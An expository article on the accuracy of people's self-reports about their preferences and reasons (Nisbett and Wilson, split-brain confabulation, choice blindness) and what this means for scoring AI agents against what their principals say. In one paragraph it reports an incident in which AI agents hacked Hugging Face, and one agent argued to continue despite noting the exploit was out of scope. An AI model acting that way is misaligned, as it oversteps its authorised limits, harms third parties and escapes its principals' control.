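# How well people know their own intentions and reasons, and whether an AI can be checked against what they say

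## Checking an AI against what a person says they intended

People can usually say what they mean to do and why they chose one thing over another. Psychologists call a person's statement about their own preferences, intentions or reasons a self-report. Self-reports carry weight because the speaker seems able to learn about their own mind through introspection, which no outside observer can do. Since the 1970s psychologists have compared self-reports with how people actually choose and feel. They have found that some sincere reports are accurate and others are wrong, and that people sometimes put an answer together only when asked. Philosophers also distinguish knowing what one intends from knowing why.

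The findings matter for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people, such as booking travel or searching property listings, with little supervision. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Testing whether an agent serves its principal requires comparing what the agent did with what the principal wanted, and the simplest way to learn what the principal wanted is to ask.

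### What the check compares

In April 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property *intent alignment*, a name that helps distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment" that also cover working out what would be good for people.

The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do and leaves out its knowledge and skill. In Christiano's example, A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted and had a false belief about what that was. (In philosophers' terms, he means "what H wants" *de dicto*, whatever that may be. Read *de re*, the phrase would mean the particular thing H in fact wants, the oranges.) Teaching A about H's tastes would make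 it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI would still try to learn those tastes, and would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

Doing what a person wants an AI to do is also narrower than pursuing that person's goals. A post on an alignment research forum, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, gives the example of an employer who wants their parents to be well looked after but does not intend an employee to do it. A tester who scored the employee on the parents' welfare would be using the wrong standard.

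A tester cannot directly observe either half of the definition. Christiano himself thought it unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and thought "what H wants" even more problematic. The tester therefore uses the agent's behaviour as a substitute for its aim, and some record of the principal's wishes as a substitute for the wishes themselves. That record is called the reference, and the tester scores the behaviour against it. Researchers call the reference ground truth when they assume that it contains no errors.

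If an agent's behaviour and the reference disagree, the agent may have been after something else, or it may have tried and failed, as with the apples. The reference may also be wrong about what the principal intended, though in some cases this isn't a concern. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and argued for continuing anyway. Any sensible account of what its principal intended would agree that the exploit was out of scope. Everyday errands are harder to check, because the principal may be the only source for what they wanted.

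There are good grounds for using the principal's own statement as the reference. Nobody else can observe the intention, and the tester can collect the statement before the agent starts work. The timing matters because, as Großmann points out, "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If nobody fixes the meaning in advance, almost any bad result can later pass as "unintended". He compares the problem with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what the person could have known at the time. A statement can also be as exact as the speaker cares to make it. The main alternative is a record of past choices, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) argues that a limited number of choices typically cannot pin down a preference, whereas words in principle can.

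### Five questions for a principal

A tester who checks an AI by asking its principal has to decide what to ask. Suppose a woman who is moving to a new city wants an AI agent to go through rental listings and send her a shortlist of flats. The tester could ask her any of five questions, and the accuracy of each answer depends on a different fact.

| Question | An answer she might give | What makes the answer accurate |
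|---|---|---|
| What do you want the agent to do? | Send me five flats to view by Friday. | That is what she has settled on |
| Why do you prefer these flats to the others? | The commute is short. | Her choice would have been different, or less likely, with a longer commute |
| Which of these two flats would you pick? | The one near the station. | She picks it when the choice is real |
| How will you feel living there? | Much less tired than now. | She is much less tired after the move |
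| Do you approve of this shortlist? | Yes, it looks good. | She does approve of it, having understood what is on it |

The *what* question asks for an intention, something a person has settled on doing or bringing about. She is unlikely to be wrong that she wants five flats by Friday, but she may well leave things out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, on a ticket that may be nonrefundable.

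When she answers the *why* question, she gives a stated reason, the consideration she offers for her choice. Her answer doesn't settle whether that consideration was also a cause, a factor whose absence would have changed the choice or made it less likely. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people sometimes misreport the causes of their choices. But in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), many of the people asked to choose between homes to rent could say quite accurately how much size and other attributes had affected their choices.

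People sometimes say they would choose one option while expecting another to make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this with hypothetical scenarios in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* In one scenario, patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver compared two nearly identical apartments. One meant a 45-minute drive to work and a rent of about 20% of monthly income. The other meant a 10-minute drive and a rent of about 40%. Each patient said which apartment they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Of 425 people, 84% named the same apartment both times. Another 11% said they would take the cheaper apartment but expected to be better off with the short drive, and 5% said the reverse.

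Across all the scenarios, what people said they would choose matched what they said would make them happier 83% of the time on average. A tester who asks only one of the two questions can therefore infer the other answer for most people, but will be wrong for roughly one in six. Some of the mismatches are surely noise. When students chose between a free sliced apple and a free sliced orange, where little besides enjoyment should matter, about 5% of those who expected one to make them happier still gave conflicting answers. But noise would produce mismatches equally in both directions, and those in the flat scenario ran more in one direction. In every scenario that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happy. Both answers can be true, since someone can expect a more pleasant life near the office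 and still decide to save the rent. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to explain choices beyond expected happiness.

According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), people know which of two outcomes will be more pleasant but are worse at predicting how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last. The common error is overestimation, which Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. Accuracy also depends on how far ahead people predict. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults in Australia predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On days when people had expected to feel better than usual, they did, and they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points on a 100-point scale. Predictions of how strong feelings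 would be were less accurate over a week. Participants predicted negative feelings averaging 39.7 but, looking back seven days later, rated them at 31.6.

Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they later reported. Moving into a purchased home was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain. A buyer who expected to be happier in the new home may well have been right, though probably too optimistic about how much happier. A tester can therefore expect fewer errors from an agent that ranks homes by a person's forecasts than from one that weighs the size of the expected gain against the price.

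Approval is a weak reference because it comes last, when the woman has seen the result and the agent has had a chance to influence her. She can be right that she likes the five flats on the list without knowing that the agent passed over a better one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the more general worry that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what they want.

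### Sincere and accurate

A statement about oneself is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. A sincere statement can be inaccurate, just as an honest eyewitness can pick out the wrong man. The cases that follow involve only sincere speakers, because lying raises separate problems, such as what the principal stands to gain and whether anyone could detect the lie.

This helps less than one might hope, because a tester can do a good deal to encourage sincerity but much less to ensure accuracy. Ellis and Huang ran an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then, with those choices still in view, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 new, similar problems. Their bonus could depend on how well the agent did, so they had good reason to write what they believed about their own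 preferences. Ellis and Huang then gave the instructions to one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and the 13 past choices to another, and had each predict what the person would pick in the new problems.

The copy with the instructions got 71% right and the copy with the choices got 74%. A copy that knew nothing about the person got 65%, so the instructions helped, but not by much. Participants also chose which kind of agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly better than chance.

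The experiment shows that sincere people with money at stake can misjudge how well their own words represent them, and a tester who has only the words cannot tell from them whether this has happened. The three-point gap does not show that people lack knowledge of their own preferences, since much of their difficulty may have been in putting those preferences into words. When the researchers had Claude write the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent with those instructions scored 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the participants' own. Choices between lotteries are also unlike most things that people delegate.

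### The woman and the flats

In the shortlist example, the agent asks the woman what matters to her in a flat, and she says, and believes, that the commute matters most. The agent sorts the listings by travel time to her office and sends her five flats, all close to work and rather small.

She has also spent the previous month looking through listings herself and saving the ones she liked. Where two flats cost the same, she has nearly always saved the larger one, even when it would add half an hour to the journey.

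A tester has to decide whether to score the agent against her statement or her choices. The same behaviour scores well against her statement but badly against her choices. An agent that had ignored her answer and sent five large flats on the edge of the city would have scored well against her choices.

The agent has reasons to follow either her remark about the commute or the flats she saved. She told the agent what she wanted, and an agent that overrules her because of her browsing history is doing something she did not ask for. Perhaps she has had enough of long journeys and wants help to stop falling for big living rooms. The saved listings may also reflect which flats had the best photographs. But she saved those flats while looking at actual rooms and prices, and her remark about the commute may be only a guess at what she cares about. It may also be a good answer to a different question,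 such as how she expects to feel on a weekday morning.

"The commute matters most" could be an instruction to sort by commute or a report on how she chooses. An instruction doesn't describe her, so it can't be false. If she meant it as a report, it is false, or at least her saved listings are evidence against it. She may not have had either meaning in mind.

Ellis and Huang had to settle the same question to score their agents. They used people's later choices as ground truth, so when a person's instructions conflicted with a later choice, they counted the instructions as wrong. They acknowledge that a principal's true preferences may be unclear in such cases. In their data, the agent given the instructions and the agent given the choices disagreed in 25% of cases. Given both sources, Claude sided with the instructions in 67% of those conflicts, while GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model run for comparison,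 did so in 49% of its own conflicts. An agent may therefore already be resolving such conflicts for its principal, and how it resolves them depends partly on which company's model it uses.

Christiano's definition does not settle the matter either. An agent that sorts by commute and one that sorts by size could both be trying to do what the woman wants, with different beliefs about what that is. The agent could show her the saved listings, point out the mismatch and ask again. She would give another sincere answer, and the tester would have to decide how far to rely on that one too.

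## Explaining one's own choices by inference

If the agent asks the woman why she keeps saving large flats, she will probably answer within seconds. The best-known account of how people produce such answers is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They observed that people usually cannot say how they recalled their mother's maiden name, but will talk fluently about why they took a job or like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are no more aware of the mental process behind taking the job than of the one behind recalling the name, and that they are fluent about the job because they already have ideas about why anyone takes one.

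### How the account works

The sequence that Nisbett and Wilson propose runs roughly as follows:

1. Something in the situation affects what a person chooses, judges or does. Psychologists call the influence a stimulus and the result a response.
2. Someone asks the person why they responded as they did.
3. The person does not consult a memory of how the stimulus led to the response. There may be no such memory, and Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people seldom look for one.
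4. The person judges instead what would be a plausible cause of a response like that one.
5. The person reports the most plausible candidate and believes it.

A man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he reached that explanation by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties. He used his private knowledge only to check quickly that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

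People get their ideas of plausible causes partly from their culture, which supplies explicit rules (drivers stop because the light changes) and unspoken assumptions (a gift of flowers cheers people up). They may also have noticed a pattern in their own behaviour, such as feeling grouchy after a bad round of golf. When none of these helps, they can connect a cause to an effect because the two seem alike. In Nisbett and Wilson's view, people go wrong by applying a reasonable theory to a case it does not fit, not because most such theories are false.

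The account therefore predicts accurate reports as well as mistaken ones. A report will be right when the real cause comes easily to mind, people expect it to have that effect, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger walks up to someone, hits them and leaves, the victim will correctly explain why they dislike him.

People can be expected to misreport the cause of a choice when that cause is hard to notice or seems too trivial to matter. Nisbett and Wilson's examples include the order in which people look at things, the surroundings in which they see them, and events that did not happen. Reports should become less accurate with delay, because people forget the actual influence but keep their theory of what influenced them. A woman who views a pleasant flat straight after a dreadful one may rate it too highly, and she is unlikely to mention the dreadful one when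 she explains why she liked it.

If people explain themselves using theories they share with everyone around them, an outsider with the same theories should explain them equally well. Much of the later argument is about this further prediction.

### Detergent, stockings and string

Nisbett and Wilson tested the account with a series of small studies. In most of them, they changed one feature of a situation for some participants but not others. They compared the groups to see whether the feature had made a difference, then checked what the participants said against that result.

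In one study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring particular words to mind later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs had the intended effect, and on average they raised the frequency of the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when the researchers asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

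When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third of the students said that they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this showed real awareness. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many the pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%, so for at least one word, the number who reported an influence was more than twice the estimate.

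It is hard to tell from the same figures which students were mistaken. If 10% would have given the target word anyway, roughly half of those who gave it after learning the pair were not influenced by the pair. A student who attributed his answer to his mother's laundry may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson similarly noted that the planted influence was often necessary for a response but not sufficient, so participants could be right that something else had mattered more.

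In the stocking study, psychologists posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. A similar study of four different nightgowns, with 378 people, also found that people favored the right-most item.

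Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord.

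Even those people may not have been remembering what had helped them. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, was useless. Everyone who saw it before the useful hint said it had helped them and denied that the useful hint had played any part.

People also reported influences that had not existed. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one.

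These results do not measure how often people misreport causes in ordinary life. By their own account, Nisbett and Wilson picked the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at guessing which features would matter. They also conceded that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have reported one because the experimenter seemed to expect it. In a 1978 article on four experiments, Wilson and Nisbett nevertheless concluded that people's reports may be of little use as a guide to the true causes of their behaviour.

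### A patient with a divided brain

In 1978 the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a more extreme case, a patient called P.S. whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of his brain to control his epilepsy. After this operation, a picture flashed to the left of where a person is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand and in most people cannot speak. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

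The shovel matched the snow, but P.S.'s left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen any snow. When the researchers asked him about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga later called the left hemisphere's capacity to produce such explanations the "interpreter".

P.S.'s remark about the shed is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or actions. It closely follows the last two steps of Nisbett and Wilson's sequence, since P.S. looked at the shovel and found something in view that would explain it. He showed no sign of noticing that he lacked the information he needed.

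It is much less clear what the case implies about people with intact brains. Surgery had removed the route by which the speaking half of P.S.'s brain could have learned the real cause, so the case shows what a person may do without that information, but not how often healthy people lack it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, point out a further difficulty. Researchers can recognise a patient's confabulation because it so clearly contradicts the facts. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that healthy people confabulate plausibly, and nobody had an agreed example of a genuine introspective report to compare such answers with. Johansson and colleagues therefore secretly swapped the item a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, so that they could compare explanations of real choices with explanations of choices the person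 never made.

### Why an inference feels like an observation

People who explain themselves by inference do not usually feel that they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was partly because people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including their sensations, what they are attending to and what they plan to do. They can easily assume that they also know how they make their choices. People also mistake one step in a process for the whole process. An acquaintance of the researchers said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but he could not say how he had remembered that.

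Everyday life does little to correct such mistakes. An insomniac who blames stress can nearly always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can credit exhaustion. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel most certain when the possible causes were few, noticeable and plausible, even if none of them had any effect. If they were right, a tester should not treat the woman's confidence about the commute as evidence that the commute has been influencing her choices.

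The psychologist Emily Pronin used the term *introspection illusion* for a related difference in how people judge themselves and others. People judge themselves largely by what they find by looking inward and give little weight to their own behaviour, but they judge others by behaviour and discount what those people say about their own thoughts. Even participants who received very detailed reports of other people's introspections rated those reports as unreliable while trusting their own. As a result, each member of a group can believe that they are less biased or less conformist than the rest.

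The woman may therefore trust her remark about the commute while a tester trusts her saved listings. Pronin's work explains why each would be confident but not which of them is right, since a person can give too much weight to an introspection that happens to be true.

### Participants against outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson summarise the most direct test of whether people know more than outsiders about their own reasons, an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Female participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the participant expected to meet her.

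Participants then rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and said how each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive. Nisbett and Bellows compared the averages using correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

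| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their judgement of intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson explained this by proposing that everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. On the other three judgements, participants' reports were no guide to the actual effects, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had reached their answers in the same way. They proposed that researchers should credit people with awareness of a cause only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has a general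 description of the situation.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and found what they considered clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. They urged researchers to study when people have such access rather than whether they do.

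One weakness of the design is that it had only five factors, so each correlation in the table compares five pairs of averages. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. The high figures for agreement with observers are also based on five points.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Nisbett and Bellows measured the effect of the spilled coffee by comparing people who had read about it with people who had not, so they could not tell how much it had affected any one reader. Some readers may have disliked the applicant's clumsiness while others found it endearing. Even if each of them knew how the spill had affected their judgment, the averages would have shown neither the effect nor the knowledge. Later researchers, including Morris and colleagues, have dealt with this by comparing each person's report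 with their own choices.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that using agreement between participants and observers as evidence that people lack access confounds any test of the theory. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, as when one reads a thermometer and the other knows what the weather is usually like in June. The objection is strongest for the judgement of intelligence, where shared beliefs happened to be correct, so a participant with perfect insight would also have agreed with the observers. It is weaker where both groups made the same mistakes, because perfect insight would not have produced them.

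More experiments followed, and reviewers have read them differently. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, say later research clearly showed that participants predicted their own responses better than observers could. Johansson and colleagues say the debate stalled. They quote the psychologist Peter White, who judged in the 1980s that the tests had been inconclusive. White also thought the original proposal was untestable, because researchers could not establish how much introspection contributed to any report.

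### What the stocking shoppers were right about

Another objection to the stocking study is that the shoppers were not mistaken about their reasons. Smith and Miller raised it first, and Newell and Shanks develop it. They distinguish the thoughts that prompt a decision at the time (its proximal cause) from earlier events that led to those thoughts (a distal cause). Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so. She knows why she ordered it, even if she doesn't know where the belief came from.

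Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time and preferred the current pair if it was no worse than the last. Wilson and Nisbett had confirmed that people examined the stockings from left to right, and when all the pairs are identical, anyone following this rule ends up with the pair on the right. A shopper who said she chose on quality would be describing her rule correctly, and she would also be right to deny that she cared about position. To show an unconscious influence, the researchers would have had to find shoppers who denied comparing the pairs in sequence, but they did not ask about this. Newell and Shanks compare the case to a woman who sees flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday, a choice nobody would attribute to an unconscious influence of the day of the week.

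The rule is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson had wondered whether shoppers were carrying over a habit of looking around before choosing. But nobody established that the shoppers used the rule. Even if they did, some of what they said was false, because the pair they chose was no better than the others.

The order of viewing matters for checking an AI even if the shopper describes her rule accurately. Order still helped cause her choice, because a shopper using the same rule from right to left would have picked the left-most pair. An agent that shows the woman five nearly equal flats decides which one she sees last, so she could explain her choice honestly and still leave out the agent's influence on it.

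*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) defends introspection on related grounds. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and have then blamed introspection for failing to reveal the causes. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back on a past decision. On this reading, the shoppers' answers are poor evidence against introspection because the interviewer asked about something else. This argument defends introspection better than it defends stated reasons. A tester who asks the woman why she saved a flat wants to know what would have changed her mind, and she has to answer by reasoning about herself or looking back.

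Another objection is that identical stockings led shoppers to make up reasons. They had no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. This does not show that people are wrong about their reasons when they have them. The result is therefore weaker evidence about choosing between flats, which differ in ways that matter. It may still apply to the last few on a shortlist, where the remaining differences are small.

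Experts who repeatedly weigh the same kinds of evidence provide a test under better conditions, because researchers can work out from many decisions how much weight each person gave to each piece of information. Newell and Shanks discuss a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights the brokers said they used correlated at only 0.34 with the weights implied by their selections. They point out that such studies often ask for the weights once, at the end of a long session, and that a person may have insight without being able to express it in numbers.

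One study asked general practitioners to recognise their own approach instead of describing it. The doctors first made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 bar charts, each showing how one doctor in the study had weighed the information, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

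Nisbett and Wilson argued that when experts show some insight, they are reciting rules they learned in training. That does not easily explain how a doctor could pick out her own chart from those of other doctors. But she might have learned her habits by watching herself at work, without any direct view of how she reaches a decision. Also, about half the time, the doctors did not include their own chart among their picks. For a tester, the result suggests that a principal who struggles to describe what she wants may do better choosing among several descriptions.

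### What the criticism leaves standing

The strongest claims of 1977 have not held up. The evidence from doctors is hard to reconcile with the idea that people know nothing about their own choices beyond what an outsider could guess, and by 2002 Wilson himself accepted that the original paper had gone too far. Newell and Shanks go much further in rejecting the 1977 claims, concluding that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014), in a published reply, agree that the evidence is only as good as the measures of awareness behind it, but say the review understates the evidence. They also think the way the mind is organised makes it likely that information will sometimes affect people without their being able to report it.

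The narrower claim that remains is that people tend to leave out influences that do not look like reasons, such as a word they memorised earlier or the order in which they saw things, and readily offer a more sensible reason instead. Newell and Shanks do not dispute that the shoppers left out position, but they argue that the shoppers were not wrong to do so. The sensible reason may also be true, as it probably was for many of the students in the detergent study.

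Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outside observer also remains useful, though agreement with the observer doesn't show that a person lacks insight. Almost anyone asked to guess what matters to a woman moving to a new city for work would mention the commute. If she mentions it too, she may be right, but the tester learns little that a stranger couldn't have guessed. A stranger would not guess that she could never live above a bakery because the smell reminds her of a job she hated. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can know more than observers about unusual reactions like this, although they thought such cases were rare.

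## Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for a rejected one without their knowledge. In most cases people did not object, and they gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had actually rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

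### The face experiment

The researchers, most of them at Lund University in Sweden, told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each person looked at 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. After six of these choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked the person why they had chosen it. In three of the six cases, it was the photograph the person had turned down.

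To make the swap, the experimenter hid a second card, showing the other face, behind each of the two on display. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the cards face down, slid the hidden one forward and covered the original with his sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the photograph.

Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Some saw swaps between fairly similar faces, which independent raters had given an average similarity score of 5.7 out of 10. Others saw swaps between less similar faces, which averaged 3.4.

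The researchers counted a swap as noticed at the time if the participant gave any sign that something had gone wrong. They excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. (Some later papers give this as 13% of participants, but each participant faced three swaps, so the share who caught at least one could be higher.)

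After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. In total, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting detections by people who also picked out photographs that had not been swapped.

Participants noticed more swaps with unlimited time than with a fixed two or five seconds, and they did no better with five seconds than with two. The similarity of the faces made no difference. Even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

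Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked everyone who had not yet voiced suspicion whether they would notice if an experiment secretly swapped their choices. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. A principal's assurance that she would have spotted a mistake is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson and colleagues expected people to explain a swapped photograph differently from one they had really chosen, perhaps with shorter, vaguer and less confident explanations and more nervous laughter. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found almost no difference. The explanations averaged 38 characters for swapped photographs and 33 for the others, and the two kinds were equally emotional, detailed and certain. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

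The researchers raised the possibility that ordinary explanations are made up too, and that truthful ones are the exception. But the fact that a made-up explanation can pass for a truthful one does not show that other explanations are made up. The explanations were also very short, about the length of "She has nice eyes and a kind smile", so any difference between made-up and truthful ones would be hard to detect.

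What people said was more revealing than how they said it. The researchers sorted the explanations of swapped photographs into eight categories, ranging from clearly made up to clearly truthful. An explanation was clearly made up if it cited something that only the swapped-in face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had picked her for her dark hair. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), gives the example of a pair of earrings. Such an explanation cannot describe the original choice, and it is confabulation if the speaker believes it. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", fell in the middle because they would fit either face.

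At the truthful end, people described the face they had originally chosen. One participant said she had chosen a woman for her smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. The researchers counted an explanation in either extreme category only if all the raters agreed on it.

The truthful explanations show that some people who missed the swap still remembered the face they had preferred, and did not just invent a reason to fit the card in their hand. This does not prove that the smile caused the choice, since a person can remember a smile that made no difference.

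### Jam, pensions and opinions

The faces belonged to strangers, and the choice between them had no consequences. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested the method on shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. The researchers invited 180 people to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each container looked ordinary but was two jars joined at the base, with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. While the shopper was rating a sample, an experimenter closed the lid and turned the container over. The shopper then tried the preferred sample again and explained the choice, without being told that it was now the other product. Each shopper had either the jams or the teas swapped.

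Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to about a third when the researchers also counted swaps that shoppers said afterwards they had noticed, and those where shoppers had merely remarked that the second sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter. Even when the swap was between spicy cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed less than half by any of these measures. In this study, shoppers noticed significantly more swaps between the most different products than between the most similar ones.

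Hall and colleagues had also promised half the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference to how often shoppers detected the swaps for jam. For tea, shoppers promised a gift detected 20% of the swaps, against 46% for the others. The researchers allowed that a gift might make people less willing to complain, but thought it more likely that some shoppers without a gift had falsely claimed to notice.

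McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, used a decision that looked more serious, asking 100 people to build hypothetical pension portfolios of three to six funds from realistic brochures. Participants spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each portfolio. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one of the chosen funds before showing the portfolio on a screen and asking the participant to explain it. The first replacement was similar in risk to the original fund, and the second was very different.

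The 98 people who finished detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of the changes. This is a range because the experimenters stopped as soon as someone caught a change, so they had to estimate how many people who caught the similar replacement would also have caught the different one. Each extra minute spent on the portfolio raised the chance of detection by about 4 percentage points, and each correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge by about 8. Each additional fund in the portfolio lowered it by about 6.

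The explanations were fuller than those for the faces, and raters could often tell which fund a participant meant. Of 115 explanations of undetected changes, 62% described the fund the participant had originally chosen. Another 20% were confabulations that fit only the replacement. For example, one participant who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds praised the economic boom in Asia. The raters agreed on the category for 71% of the explanations, so these shares are approximate. Still, most participants who missed a change seem to have explained their original choice without checking it against the screen.

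Researchers at Lund's Choice Blindness Lab have also used the method on opinions, secretly altering people's survey answers about moral attitudes in 2012 and political attitudes in 2013. The online textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* (UCF Pressbooks) describes a study of this kind from before an election. The researchers asked people to choose between left-wing and right-wing policies, secretly recorded the opposite answers and asked for an explanation. Many people defended policies they had just rejected. These results are more troubling than those with faces, since most people would expect to recognise their own politics.

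People notice more of the changes when they care about the answer. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reviews several such cases. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. People answering a questionnaire about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost all the altered answers. Two other studies found that people were more likely to catch a change to an opinion they had felt strongly about.

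### Did people notice and say nothing?

Hall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that participants who noticed a swap kept quiet out of politeness. Shoppers should find it easy to say that a second taste seems different, and the researchers explained the trick before asking whether anyone had noticed, which if anything encouraged people to claim that they had. When told, many participants looked surprised and some did not believe the researchers. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as people who had received what they chose.

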